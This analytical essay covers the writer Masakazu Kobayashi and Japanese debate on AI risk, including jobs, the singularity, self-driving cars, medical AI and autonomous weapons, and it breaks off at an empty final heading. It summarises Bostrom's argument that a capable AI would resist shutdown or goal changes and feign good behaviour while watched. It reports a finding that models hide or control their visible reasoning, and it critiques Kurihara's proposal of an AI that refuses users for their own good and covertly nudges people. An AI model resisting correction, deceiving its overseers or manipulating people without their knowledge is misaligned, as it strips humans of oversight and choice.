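# Masakazu Kobayashi's place in Japanese public debate on AI risk

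## Kobayashi and the debate that reached Japan in 2015

Masakazu Kobayashi (小林雅一, born 1963) is a Japanese technology writer who explains artificial intelligence and its dangers to general readers, in small paperbacks and in columns for the website Gendai Business. His two books on whether AI is a threat came out in 2015 and 2017. In those years several alarming ideas about AI were reaching Japan from Britain and the United States: that it might end the human race, would overtake human intelligence around 2045, and could do about half of all jobs. Kobayashi reported these ideas and disagreed with a good part of them.

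### Career and books

*人工知能の近未来* (2015) (The Near Future of AI) includes a short profile of Kobayashi. For this pamphlet, the Tokyo policy institute NIRA asked five experts how AI would change life over the next five to ten years. Kobayashi earned a science degree and then a master's at the University of Tokyo. He worked for the electronics maker Toshiba, the business and technology magazine publisher Nikkei BP, and Yomiuri America, and he taught part-time at Keio University's institute for media and communications. In 2006 he became a research fellow at the research institute of KDDI (KDDI総研), one of Japan's big telephone companies, and he still held that post in August 2015. He was also a visiting associate professor at a graduate school of information security.

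So his trade was studying the IT industry, and he did not build AI systems himself. NIRA's editors praised his eye for where that industry was heading and his advice to Japanese companies, and his own page in the pamphlet is mostly in that vein. Japanese universities and firms, he told the interviewer, had missed their chance in 2006 with deep learning, the method of training many-layered networks on large amounts of data that lies behind most recent AI. They were now founding research institutes in a hurry to catch up. He thought this would waste taxpayers' money unless individual researchers first acquired a broader outlook and sounder judgement. Only at the end did he turn to danger, and there he talked about weapons. (It is a one-page interview that somebody else edited, so the proportions prove little.)

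Kobayashi had already published *クラウドからAIへ* (From the Cloud to AI) with Asahi Shinsho in 2013. Kodansha published his *AIの衝撃* (The Impact of AI) in March 2015, with a subtitle that translates as "Is artificial intelligence the enemy of humankind?" His *AIが人間を殺す日* (The Day AI Kills People) came out with Shueisha in July 2017. Its subtitle lists the areas where he expected the deaths, which were cars, medicine and weapons. The danger he had in mind was people handing over control of machines, which is more ordinary than the near science fiction the title suggests.

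These books are shinsho (新書), small, cheap paperbacks that each explain one subject to general readers. Publishers issue them in long numbered series; *The Impact of AI* is number 2307 in Kodansha's. The University of Tokyo's English page lists a later example, *AI Shinsei* (2022), by Ryota Kobayashi (a different Kobayashi) and Shinomoto, as a 288-page "Paperback Pocket Edition". Oxford's Very Short Introductions are a rough English equivalent, though shinsho follow the news more closely. In the preface to the 2017 book, which Mun (文, 2018) translated into Korean as *AI가 인간을 해치는 날*, Kobayashi told readers that they would need no specialist knowledge. Gendai Business (現代ビジネス), Kodansha's news and commentary website, has much the same audience of office workers and managers who follow business and current affairs, and who might read a column about AI without ever buying a book on it.

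Readers expect a shinsho author to summarize a subject, and they don't much mind if he adds nothing to it. A fair judgement of Kobayashi has to allow for that. Much of his job was to tell people in Japan what Stephen Hawking or a team at Oxford had said and whether to believe it.

### The warnings of 2014 and 2015

AI was already in the news for other reasons. In *人工知能の倫理* (The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence), a paper for a government council, Kukita (久木田, 2017) described a "third AI boom" after those of the 1950s and the 1980s. Both earlier booms ended in disappointment and a "winter" for research. Kukita thought the third was different because people were using the technology in transport, medicine, shops, policing and many other areas. A warning about AI in 1985 would have concerned machines that hardly anyone had encountered, but by 2015 a Japanese household might own a robot vacuum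 cleaner, and SoftBank's talking robot Pepper had sold out within minutes.

The warnings came from famous men, none of whom worked in AI research. Scientific American's *Artificial Intelligence Is Not a Threat—Yet* collects the three that spread most widely. In a tweet in August 2014, Elon Musk, head of the rocket company SpaceX, recommended a new book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes". That December the physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race". In January 2015 Bill Gates, co-founder of Microsoft, said he was also worried about superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people at almost every mental task.

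The argument that these remarks mostly leave out is in the book Musk recommended, Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which Oxford University Press published in 2014. It starts from the claim that we can't infer a system's aims from its ability. A machine could be brilliant at reaching goals and still have a goal that no sane person would choose, because its makers specified it badly. Bostrom gave an example in a TED talk that circulated with Japanese subtitles, *コンピュータが人間より知的になったとき何が起きるか?* (What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?). In the example, an AI's makers tell it to make people smile. While it is weak, it does amusing things. Once it is powerful enough, it puts electrodes in everyone's facial muscles because that works better.

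A capable enough system could work out that it would produce no smiles if people switched it off or its makers gave it a new goal. It would then have a reason to prevent both, even without malice or fear of death. It would also have a reason to behave well for as long as its makers could still stop it, so good behaviour in early tests would be weak evidence of safety. This is the core of Bostrom's case, which depends on machines becoming that capable and pursuing goals that consistently before anyone has learned how to specify goals properly, but not on this happening by any particular date.

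Alongside the press coverage, there was an academic debate about Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. According to Goertzel's (2015) summary, Bostrom concluded that governments should regulate advanced AI heavily and perhaps confine its development to a small group of approved researchers. Goertzel builds AI systems himself and wrote as a critic. Brundage (2015) reviewed the book in the journal *Futures* under the title *Taking superintelligence seriously*.

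General readers in Japan seem to have encountered less of the debate than of the headlines. *人工知能が人類を超える時、何が起きるのか?* (2015) (What Happens When AI Surpasses Humanity?) was an interview with the AI researcher Hiroshi Yamakawa, published in the advertising company Dentsu's journal in August 2015. Its introduction treated the warnings from Hawking and Gates as news that everybody remembered, then moved straight on to AI's promise for marketing. A book notice in the magazine *産業能率* (2016) (Industrial Efficiency) mentioned phone apps, robot vacuum cleaners and self-driving cars, then unnamed eminent scholars and businessmen who warned that AI would destroy humanity. Neither introduction explained why it might. Two introductions are thin evidence, but they suggest that someone who read about the debate in passing would have learned that important people were afraid, without a clear idea of what they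 feared.

### 2045, and half of all jobs

The date came from the American inventor Ray Kurzweil. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) he predicted a "singularity", a point at which machine intelligence far surpasses human intelligence and change becomes too fast to foresee. According to an interview on the book site Five Books, he expected AI to reach the human level in 2029, followed by an explosion of intelligence and the uploading of human minds to computers by 2045. The interviewee rightly calls Kurzweil "fantastically optimistic", since he was looking forward to the singularity.

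In Japan the forecast became known as "the 2045 problem" (2045年問題), and the mood around it was rather different. Engineers were already discussing the subject before The Impact of AI appeared. In 2014, according to NIRA, an information processing journal ran a feature by Masahiko Tsukamoto and thirteen others on whether the singularity was thirty years away. In her introduction to NIRA's pamphlet, Reiko Kanda wrote that the prospect of AI passing human intelligence in 2045 had set off an international debate, with some people expecting a new age and others the end of humankind. Kobayashi noticed the change of mood too, and told readers of his 2017 book that Kurzweil had not originally predicted robots ruling over people and that the story had grown as people retold it.

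Fear for jobs had a longer history in Japan. The mathematician Noriko Arai had published *コンピュータが仕事を奪う* (Computers Take Our Jobs) in 2010. In 2013 *The Future of Employment*, by Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University, found that 47 per cent of American workers were in occupations at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two. That figure changed the discussion, and in December 2015 the Nomura Research Institute, which had worked with Frey and Osborne on Japanese data, announced a figure of 49 per cent.

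Frey and Osborne took a sample of 70 from a list of 702 occupations and asked a group of machine-learning researchers which of the 70 computers could take over completely. They then fitted a statistical model to those judgements, using official scores for how much manual dexterity, originality, persuasion and so on each occupation requires. The model gave each of the 702 occupations a probability of being automatable, and the 47 per cent is the share of workers in occupations that scored above 70 per cent. Nomura's version covered 601 Japanese occupations.

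The result is an estimate of what machines could technically do, based on experts' opinions about 70 occupations. It leaves out whether a machine would be cheaper than a worker, whether the law would allow it, whether customers would accept it, and what new work might appear. It also treats each occupation as a single unit, though most people's jobs mix tasks a computer can do with tasks it can't. These limits don't make the studies useless, but the finding that half of workers are in occupations machines might be able to do spread as the claim that half of jobs will disappear. Kobayashi's own summary, at least in Mun's translation, makes the same mistake by saying the researchers predict that computers, robots and self-driving cars will take about half of the listed occupations within ten to twenty years.

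The government soon produced its own figures, which instead estimated the change in the total number of jobs. In April 2016 the economy ministry estimated that Japan would have 7.35 million fewer jobs by fiscal 2030 if it did nothing about AI and robots. It thought reforms to regulation and education, along with more cooperation between companies, could limit the loss to 1.61 million. The ministry used this difference to argue for moving faster. It worried that foreign companies would control the AI central to each business and that Japanese firms would become their subcontractors.

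### One label for all of it

Japanese writers group these claims under the name "AI threat theory" (AI脅威論), which covers any danger AI is said to pose to people, from job losses to human extinction. The last character, *ron*, can mean a theory, an argument or just a body of opinion. The phrase follows the pattern of "China threat theory", which is familiar from Japanese newspapers. Writers usually use it to describe what other people believe, and Frey, Osborne and Kurzweil would hardly have called themselves threat theorists.

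Like Kobayashi, Kumon and Hagi (公文 and 羽木, 2016) grouped the fear that AI would replace intellectual work with the singularity. They opened *AIをどう見るか* (How Should We See AI?) by presenting these as the two worries that had come with deep learning. Their method also shows that they thought the debate was taking place mainly in the West. To find out what people imagined AI to be, they had answers to the "Edge Question" translated and analysed statistically. The American website Edge puts this question each year to scientists and intellectuals, most of them Western.

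The label later came to cover a wider range of fears. Kurihara (栗原) tried to sort them in *AI 脅威論の正体と人と AI との共生* (What AI Threat Theory Really Is, and How People and AI Can Coexist). His list includes job losses and autonomous weapons, but also biased training data and the use of AI to simulate dead people, as when Japanese engineers recreated the voice of the singer Hibari Misora in 2019. The older pairing of job losses with AI surpassing human beings has also lasted. Sakuma (佐久間, 2026) discussed both in *AIはすごすぎて脅威なのか､それとも欠陥があるから問題か？* (Is AI a Threat Because It Is Too Good, or a Problem Because It Is Flawed?), part of a June 2026 series in the business magazine Tōyō Keizai titled "The Great AI Unemployment Is Coming".

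A label this broad makes it easy to answer one claim and believe that one has answered them all. Bostrom's reasoning about badly chosen goals would be unaffected if the job studies were badly wrong about carpenters or if Kurzweil's date slipped by a century. In the first chapter of his 2017 book, on what was true and false in AI threat theory, Kobayashi separated jobs from the singularity, but he treated the singularity and the warnings of 2014 together. He wrote that Hawking and Musk had issued "the same warning" as Kurzweil, and the passage does not mention Bostrom.

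## Kobayashi's argument that the danger lies in giving up control

On the cover of *The Impact of AI* Kobayashi asked whether artificial intelligence is the enemy of humankind. His interview with NIRA, two or three months after the book came out, is a fair guide to how he was answering that question in 2015. He was mostly enthusiastic. AI had recovered from its long winter around 2006, he said, when researchers began to make serious use of findings about the brain, and it would now turn ordinary products into intelligent ones and revive industries that had stopped growing. He gave self-driving cars, drones and care robots as examples. (NIRA asked each expert to recommend one book, and he chose a guide to developing a feel for the market.)

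At the end of the interview, he warned about missiles that choose their own targets. His warning did not mention superintelligence or 2045. He thought such weapons were close to practical use. The United Nations was trying to draw up a treaty against them, but he expected it to have no real force, and the only safeguard he could suggest was for each of us to keep watch. So by the summer of 2015 he was already worried about machines making decisions that people used to make.

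### The threats he set aside

Two years later he built a general argument on that worry in *The Day AI Kills People*. The summaries below follow Mun's Korean translation, which covers the foreword, the first chapter and part of the second. Kobayashi began with jobs, and he thought the famous studies had listed the wrong occupations as at risk from automation. He argued that barbers and carpenters need deft hands and have to talk to people, and that a 2015 contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had again shown how hard it is to build a humanoid robot that can do a labourer's work. He also doubted that robots would replace fashion models, asking who would want to wear what a robot had worn.

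Kobayashi did expect fund managers, loan officers, radiologists and drivers to lose their jobs. Most of their work, he argued, is pattern recognition, which means picking out objects in images, words in speech or regularities in data. A radiologist looks for the shape of a tumour in a scan, and a loan officer looks for the spending habits of somebody who won't repay. AI had already overtaken people at this, and in his view it was good at nothing else. He expected it to take several decades or longer to acquire human abilities such as insight and empathy. His argument improves on the flat estimate of "half of all jobs" because it gives a reason why one occupation is exposed and another isn't. But AI systems now write software and hold long conversations, and Kobayashi would hardly have counted either as pattern recognition in 2017.

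Kobayashi criticized the people who predicted the singularity. He wrote that Kurzweil had a reputation as an eccentric, and that the public took the idea as seriously as it did because Hawking and Musk were issuing similar warnings. He doubted that either man could tell where AI was heading, since neither was an AI expert or likely to know in detail how the systems worked, and he suspected that they wanted attention. He then quoted Andrew Ng of Stanford University, a leading figure in deep learning, who had compared the fear that AI will destroy humanity to worrying now about overpopulation on Mars. Kobayashi explained that people may settle on Mars one day, but the planet would take hundreds of years more to fill up. He didn't rule out the singularity, but he thought it was not a realistic concern for anyone alive today.

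The objection about expertise was weak because it doesn't address Hawking's reason for the warning, which readers can judge whether it comes from a physicist or a programmer. He gave that reason in October 2015 while answering questions on Reddit, and Tegmark (2015) published the exchange in *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI*. A teacher told him that the media exaggerated the dangers of AI, and that the real danger was the same as in any complicated software, unpredictable behaviour in unusual cases. That is close to Kobayashi's own position. Hawking replied with a short version of Bostrom's argument, that the risk came from competence and not from malice.

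In 2023 the objection lost most of its remaining force. Musk was again a signatory, this time of an open letter asking for a six-month pause in developing AIs more powerful than the best then available. More than 15,000 others signed it, including the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak (CIRSD, 2023). But Yoshua Bengio signed it too, and in May 2023 he and Geoffrey Hinton both signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Bengio and Hinton are two of the inventors of deep learning, the technique Kobayashi was explaining to his readers. Hinton, who had worked on neural networks for decades while they seemed to be leading nowhere, said in WNYC Studios' *Geoffrey Hinton* that it was "far too late" to stop AI. Ng still dismissed the fear of extinction in 2023, however, and so did Yann LeCun, who had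 shared computing's Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio. Readers can no longer settle the question by asking who the experts are, as Kobayashi more or less did.

Ng's comparison with Mars is reassuring only if the danger is centuries away and people could deal with it quickly once they saw it coming. Kobayashi gave no reason to believe they could, and a timescale of centuries is hard to defend after the progress AI has made since 2017.

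### Control as the last thing to automate

Kobayashi wrote that experts called the threat he considered real "human out of the loop". He also used a simpler name, super-automation (スーパー・オートメーション). Both terms describe a machine that decides and acts without a person's decision, whereas with a "human in the loop" a person keeps the final say. He was borrowing here from the same Western debate he had just been criticizing. Perkowitz (2016), in *Removing Humans from the AI Loop*, had already used the phrase in a review of two books for an American magazine, under a line about whether AI was a threat to humankind.

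Kobayashi supported the idea with a short history of industry. Steam engines drove the locomotives and looms of the first industrial revolution, and electric motors drove the assembly lines of the second. The third brought computers and industrial robots, but the robots cut and welded exactly as engineers had programmed them to. In all three, machines supplied power or repeated fixed movements while people kept control. In the fourth, which he saw beginning with AI and internet-connected devices, people were about to hand over control as well. He called this the last stage of automation and thought that a failure here could be catastrophic in a way that earlier failures were not.

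This account oversimplifies the history, because machines have been controlling things for a long time. James Watt fitted steam engines with speed governors in the 1780s, and aircraft have had autopilots for about a century. Kobayashi makes a better version of the argument in his foreword. People already trust their lives to trains and jets they don't understand, he wrote, and society can accept that because the engineers who build them do understand them and can step in when something breaks. With modern AI, even the engineers may not understand what they have built.

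These are two different worries. People may stop making a decision altogether, or they may keep making it without knowing the reasons for the advice they follow. Kobayashi's examples of cars and weapons mostly illustrate the first worry, and his example of hospitals illustrates the second. The distinction matters because putting a human in the loop does not by itself help that person understand the machine.

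### Cars

Kobayashi presented the carmakers' case fairly. American research attributed about 94 per cent of road accidents to human error, and computers don't drive drunk, fall asleep or get distracted by phones. He also saw why Japan couldn't stay out of self-driving cars. If electric motors replaced petrol engines and software replaced drivers, much of what Toyota and Nissan knew about making cars would lose its value, and Japan had little else to rely on after its electronics industry declined. But he doubted whether the machines were reliable enough.

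His best example is a stretch of roadworks where cones lead traffic around a hole, across the centre line and past a red light, while a worker waves drivers through with a flag. A self-driving car of that period combined rules written by programmers, such as stopping at a red light, with statistical software that estimated the positions of moving objects from imprecise sensor readings, and with neural networks that recognized those objects. At the roadworks, the statistical software finds that the cones mark the only way round the hole, but the car can't proceed because its rules forbid crossing the line and passing the light, and it can't interpret the flag. Kobayashi argued that no programmer could list every such situation in advance. Several companies planned to have a person take over by remote control when a car got stuck, and Nissan showed such a system in Las Vegas in January 2017.

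The second chapter opens with a crash that killed the driver of a Tesla Model S on a Florida highway on 7 May 2016. The car was on Autopilot, Tesla's system for partly automated driving, which could steer, brake, follow the car in front and change lanes. An oncoming lorry turned left across its path, and the car didn't brake. Kobayashi gave its speed as 65 miles an hour, though American investigators put it at 74. The car went under the high trailer, lost its roof, broke through a fence and hit a utility pole. Tesla first suggested that Autopilot had failed to tell the white trailer from the sky. Later it maintained that Autopilot had worked normally and that the automatic brakes had not, which puzzled drivers who had thought the brakes were part of Autopilot.

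Kobayashi expected the Florida crash to go down in history as the first in which a mistaken judgement by AI killed somebody. He also mentioned a fatal crash in China that January, but Tesla said it couldn't tell whether Autopilot had been on. He saw a warning in figures California had published four months before the Florida crash. The state had asked companies how far they had tested self-driving cars on its public roads over 14 months, and how often a person had needed to take over. Google had driven by far the most miles and needed the fewest interventions per mile. Tesla reported zero miles and zero interventions, although it was already selling Autopilot. As the Washington Post had put it, Tesla's customers were doing the testing. The company corrected faults as their cars reported them. Kobayashi thought this approach might be tolerable for a phone app but was badly wrong for a car.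 The figures covered only California, so Tesla may have tested on roads elsewhere.

In January 2017 the American road safety regulator, NHTSA, found no defect in Autopilot. It reasoned that Tesla had designed the system to avoid running into the vehicle ahead, that the system could not handle a lorry crossing from the side, and that Tesla had told drivers about its limits. Kobayashi explained that "no defect" meant only that the product matched Tesla's description, not that it was safe. He added that Tesla's publicity had encouraged drivers to expect more than the company promised in the small print, and that the regulator had noticed this but had not pursued it.

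Later events mostly supported him. In September 2017, two months after his book, the National Transportation Safety Board concluded that the driver had relied too heavily on the automation and that Tesla's design had allowed him to. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States to strengthen checks that drivers were paying attention. Kobayashi also reported a finding in Tesla's favour, that its crash rate had fallen by 40 per cent after it introduced automatic steering. In 2019 the research firm Quality Control Systems cast doubt on that figure by showing that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration lacked exact mileage for most of the cars used to calculate it.

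Kobayashi was most interested in the part of the investigation that dealt with "mode confusion". Control of a partly automated car passes back and forth between the driver and the software, and drivers can lose track of which of them is driving. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to make AI safe by keeping a human in the loop, because there was a human in the loop both in the Tesla and in the car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018. According to The Spectator Australia's *AI is both liberating and enslaving us* (2024), the woman in the driver's seat of the Arizona car was watching a talent show on her phone. The longer a system works well, the less reason people have to watch it, and they may also get worse at taking over. A book review in the Japanese computing magazine 情報処理 (2022) raises the same concern about airline pilots, whose physical and mental skills may weaken when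 the autopilot does the flying. Kobayashi recognized the difficulty, and reported that after the Florida crash Ford and Volvo had decided to aim straight for cars that need no driver.

Kobayashi most feared cars that a passenger could not take control of. He described a Google prototype with no steering wheel or brake pedal, both of which California had ordered the company to add, and imagined it running out of control on a motorway while its passenger could only wait for the crash. Google's driverless cars now belong to its sister company Waymo and give more than half a million rides a week. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Fortune, November 2026) reports the company's finding that, over more than 270 million driverless miles, its cars were in 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. On that record, removing the human driver is safer than relying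 on one who is only half paying attention.

Yet on 11 November 2026 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Several had driven into a construction closure, and one had tried to get round highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody was hurt, and paused its driverless freeway rides across the country. Kobayashi had described almost exactly this situation nine years earlier, though he expected the car to stop in confusion rather than drive on.

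### Medicine

In hospitals a person still makes the decision, but Kobayashi asked how long that role would remain meaningful. His main example was Watson, an IBM computer that beat two champions of the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. IBM then loaded it with cancer research and patients' genetic data so that it could advise doctors. In July 2015 doctors at the University of Tokyo's Institute of Medical Science tried it on a woman in her sixties with acute myeloid leukaemia, who had not improved after half a year on two cancer drugs. Watson's analysis of her genetic data pointed to a rarer form of the disease. The doctors changed her drugs, and two months later she went home. Kobayashi thought this was probably the first time AI had saved a life. It is a single case, and nobody can know what her doctors would have found without Watson.

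He then asked readers to imagine an illness covered by a hundred papers, ninety recommending one treatment and ten recommending a conflicting one. A system like Watson will probably suggest the majority's treatment, but occasionally the ten papers are right. If a doctor follows the ten and the patient dies, people will ask why she ignored a machine that is usually correct. Doctors will therefore find it easier to follow the machine's suggestion, and the final decision may become theirs in name only. Kobayashi saw this already happening in shogi, or Japanese chess, where professional players had begun to treat the software's moves as the right answers. This is perhaps the most useful argument in these chapters, because it explains how people could lose control without anyone deciding to take it from them.

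Doctors could at least trace how Watson had reached its advice and see which papers it had used. They couldn't do that with Deep Patient, a deep-learning system that researchers at Mount Sinai Hospital in New York developed in 2015 to predict which patients would develop any of 78 diseases, from cancers to schizophrenia. In Kobayashi's account, its accuracy astonished its developers, but they had no idea how it reached its answers, which made it a black box. He asked who would agree to a treatment if the doctor admitted to not knowing why the computer had recommended it.

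Kobayashi made Deep Patient sound better than it was. Miotto and colleagues, who built it, reported in *Deep Patient* (2016) an average score of about 0.77, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. This beat the other methods they tried, but it is far from the near-certainty that makes his dilemma so difficult. Watson also turned out to have more basic problems. In 2018 the medical news site STAT reported on internal IBM documents that described "unsafe and incorrect" treatment advice, and in 2022 IBM sold most of its Watson health business. Doctors had less reason to defer to these two systems than he expected.

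The question of how many decisions to leave to machines remained after Watson. Jiro Kokuryo, who led a programme on people and information technology for the Japan Science and Technology Agency, wrote that it had seemed a matter for later when the programme began, but that rapid adoption in medicine and other fields had made it urgent. Researchers have not solved the black-box problem either. When Kobayashi wrote, work on AI that could explain its answers had barely started. Many language models now write out steps of reasoning before they answer, but these steps are not a dependable form of the explanation he wanted. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute found that the most advanced models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and that they have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked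 to. The institute says other methods cannot yet fully replace visible reasoning.

### Weapons

In the 2017 book, Kobayashi returned to the missile from the 2015 interview, Lockheed Martin's LRASM, and described it as part of American strategy. The United States had lost its technical lead as other countries acquired nuclear and precision-guided weapons, he wrote, and the Pentagon hoped to recover it with AI. LRASM is an anti-ship missile that uses pattern recognition to find its target. He argued that older inventions, from the catapult to the nuclear bomb, had mostly given armies more destructive power or a longer reach, while the new weapons would choose the enemy and decide whether to attack, as commanders and soldiers had done. A weapon would then be a combatant in place of people rather than a tool they use.

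Kobayashi listed several weapons that could already attack on their own, including Israel's Harpy and Iron Dome and a sentry robot on South Korea's border with the North. Iron Dome shoots down incoming rockets and Harpy attacks radar transmitters, so neither has to pick out a human being. The sentry robot, which watches for intruders, is closer to what most readers would have pictured as a killer robot.

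The Pentagon answered that commanders and soldiers would keep the final decision and the responsibility for it. Kobayashi thought the official wording was so abstract that it left room for weapons to become more autonomous. His criticism had some merit, because the Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomous weapons calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, and how much control humans keep depends largely on what officers consider appropriate.

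In 2015, Kobayashi spoke prematurely of the United Nations drafting a ban on autonomous weapons. Governments agreed to start developing international rules only on 21 November 2026, at a conference in Geneva, after 13 years of discussion. *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (The Science Diplomat, November 2026) reports that experts have two years to write the text. Governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

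## How other Japanese commentators saw AI as a tool, a threat or a partner

Kobayashi worried about people who let machines make their decisions. He said much less about whether those machines could want anything, a question on which other Japanese writers disagreed with each other. The AI researcher Yutaka Matsuo thought a machine could be highly intelligent without wanting anything. Toru Nishigaki, a scholar of information and philosophy, doubted that a machine could be autonomous at all. Satoshi Kurihara, also an AI researcher, wants to build machines that pursue goals and hopes that people will learn to trust them.

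### Intelligence without life

Matsuo's *人工知能は人間を超えるか* (Will AI Surpass Human Beings?) came out in March 2015, the same month as *The Impact of AI*. He explained in the afterword that the book grew out of a presentation for an economy ministry official who had asked him to explain AI in lay terms. He wrote it in about two months because he feared that an overheated boom would end in another winter for research. He also promoted the technology. In the NIRA pamphlet where Kobayashi warned against giant projects, NIRA headed Matsuo's page with the statement that Japan had a chance of winning the race to develop AI.

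Matsuo answered the fear that AI would turn on people by arguing that a human being is intelligence plus life. The urges to stay alive, multiply and dominate come from evolution, because animals that made no effort to survive or reproduce left no descendants. A machine that recognizes, predicts and plans has no such history. Before it could want to conquer anybody, someone would have to build a system that maintains and copies itself, and Matsuo thought that making life was much harder than making intelligence. He found it comical to worry about AI developing a will of its own without life.

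Matsuo also chaired the ethics committee of the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence. Its nine members, one of them a science-fiction novelist, set out their shared position in *人工知能と倫理* (Artificial Intelligence and Ethics) (Matsuo, Nishida, Hori and colleagues, 2016). They reported that Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio had also complained, at a workshop in 2015, that people were confusing intelligence with traits that humans owe to evolution. They also argued that the frightening books all depend on an AI that rewrites itself into something better, which nobody had a workable way to build. The members admitted that they couldn't rule out the danger and that experts had misjudged technologies before.

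The committee thought people were the more immediate risk. In July 2016, police in Dallas had killed a gunman with a bomb carried by a remote-controlled robot. In China, men were falling in love with a chatbot called Xiaoice, and the committee could imagine similar software persuading people to buy things or commit crimes.

These arguments answer the film version of the threat better than they answer Bostrom, whose argument doesn't depend on AI having a survival instinct. The committee also discussed a 2016 paper by researchers at Google on what happens when designers give a system the wrong objective, and agreed that such dangers were real. In a footnote, it added that Bostrom's "paperclip maximizer" illustrates the same problem: a machine told to make as many paperclips as possible turns people into paperclips. The committee therefore accepted a central part of Bostrom's argument when other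 AI researchers made it, in an article that otherwise treats his book as alarmism.

Since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, Matsuo has been one of the government's main advisers on AI. *技術者の役割・未来* (The Role and Future of Engineers; Matsuo, 2025) lists him as chair of the AI Strategy Council from 2023 and of a study group on AI regulation from 2024. In May 2023 the council published a first list of risks: leaks of confidential data, easier crime, disinformation, cyberattacks, misuse in schools, copyright infringement and unemployment. The list, which did not include loss of control over AI, reflected much the same outlook as the ethics committee's.

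Matsuo also co-wrote *Life revolution scenario* with Hiroshi Yamakawa. It describes the obstacles to controlling ever more powerful technology while human intelligence is in charge, and proposes handing that control to a society of digital life forms. In 2015, Matsuo had been calm about AI because artificial life was difficult to make. The paper is speculative and Yamakawa is its first author, so it is a poor guide to what Matsuo tells ministers. But it is hard to reconcile with the view that only uninformed people worry about who will be in charge.

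### Rules that come from outside

Nishigaki, an emeritus professor at the University of Tokyo, made a more radical objection in *AI原論* (2018) (The Principles of AI), whose subtitle translates as "The rule of God and human freedom". Yamamoto (山本, 2019), in a review of the book, explains the definition behind it. A machine is an open system that takes its rules from outside, and an observer can in principle inspect those rules. A living thing changes its own rules as it copes with its surroundings, and the way it changes them also changes, in ways no outside observer can fully predict. A program that learns adjusts itself, but by a procedure that somebody wrote, so Nishigaki does not consider it autonomous, however complicated it becomes.

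Nishigaki applied this to a well-known experiment in which a Google system learned to pick out cats from unlabelled images. Some people concluded that it had acquired the concept of a cat. Nishigaki replied that it had sorted pictures by appearance and that one of its groups happened to match a human word. Japanese supermarkets sell the same fish as *hamachi* if it is farmed and *buri* if it is wild, and nobody could learn that distinction by looking at the fish. The example is weaker now, because a language model can explain the difference after reading about it. Nishigaki could still reply that the model reproduces a distinction that people drew for their own purposes.

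He thought the singularity was a confused idea because its supporters want to copy the human brain, which is limited, yet expect the copy to reach absolute knowledge. He traced their hopes to Jewish and Christian monotheism, with its creator, divine reason and chosen people, and pointed to the Jewish ancestry of Kurzweil and of Google's founders. This argument is the weakest part of the book, because a forecaster's religion or family doesn't show whether the forecast is right.

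Nishigaki's own fears were about responsibility. He thought a machine without free will can't be blamed for anything. When people and networks of AI systems make decisions together, it becomes hard to tell who decided what, and whoever runs the system can use it to avoid blame. He feared that the powerful would present a machine's output to the public as an oracle, and he wanted engineers to build "intelligence amplifiers" that strengthen human judgement. Kobayashi had a similar worry about the doctor who defers to the computer, but Nishigaki also expected somebody to benefit from the deference.

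His definition does little to show that machines are safe, because a system can take all its rules from outside and still surprise the people who wrote them. He conceded that inspecting an AI's rules might be very hard in practice, and that practical difficulty is what matters in a hospital or a car.

### From tool to partner

In an early 2021 paper on AI threat theory, Kurihara treated the AI of that time as a descendant of the pocket calculator. He wrote that if jobs disappear, it is because some people use the tool to take work from others. He found it odd that guidelines required AI whose workings people could understand and control, since no engineer fully understands a modern computer operating system either. He proposed having AI monitor AI. He accepted, with regret, that this would leave less and less room for people to step in, which is what alarmed Kobayashi.

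Kurihara separated tool-type AI, which carries out instructions, from autonomous AI, which has a goal and chooses its own actions to reach it. We call a washing machine automatic rather than autonomous because its goal is its makers' goal. By this test, a Roomba vacuum cleaner and Sony's robot dog Aibo are tools, even though they seem to have minds of their own. He thought such appearances caused much of the public's fear.

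Tools can still cause serious harm when they interact. Kurihara's example was the flash crash, a sudden collapse in share prices. Almost every trading program might be set to sell heavily when prices fall fast enough, and a few might also sell when words like "disaster" flood Twitter. Those few would sell first, and the resulting price drop would make all the others sell. The market would collapse even though each program had done exactly what its engineer intended. He feared the same effect in swarms of armed drones, and thought it could happen even when a person decides whether each weapon fires.

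By 2024 Kurihara was president of the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence. In Kurihara (2024), *人とAIの共生がもたらす社会変容* (How Living with AI Will Change Society), he wrote that seventy years of tool-type AI were ending. He compared ChatGPT to a penknife with ten blades, because the user still had to choose the blade, whereas an autonomous AI would understand the situation and choose for itself. He warned that people could lose control completely if an AI began rewriting its own goals. He had already said in 2021 that this must never happen, but by 2024 he expected such machines sooner and hoped for more from them.

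Kurihara wanted an AI that, unlike a tool, could refuse a request for the user's own good, as a parent might refuse a child juice for the sake of the child's health. He thought people would come to trust such an AI because it was on their side, even when it didn't obey. They might then let it settle problems such as climate change and war, which he doubted that humanity could solve alone. Tetsuzo Matsumoto, a former vice-president of SoftBank's mobile phone company, had reasoned similarly in *AIは人間社会を抜本的に変える* (AI Will Fundamentally Change Human Society, 2018). Matsumoto was certain that AI would lead to the singularity. He granted that one false step with it could destroy humanity, but expected nuclear weapons or biotechnology to do so anyway if nothing changed.

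Kurihara's plan conflicts with his own argument that following a trusted AI is a free choice and therefore different from being ruled by one. A few pages after making that argument, he imagined an AI that watches over people and nudges them without their knowledge, while they believe they are solving their problems themselves. People can't choose to follow an AI they don't know about. His favourite image for the plan came from the Chinese novel *Journey to the West*, in which the Monkey King flies to the end of the world and finds that he has never left the Buddha's palm. Kurihara objected only to the Buddha revealing himself.

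### The official line

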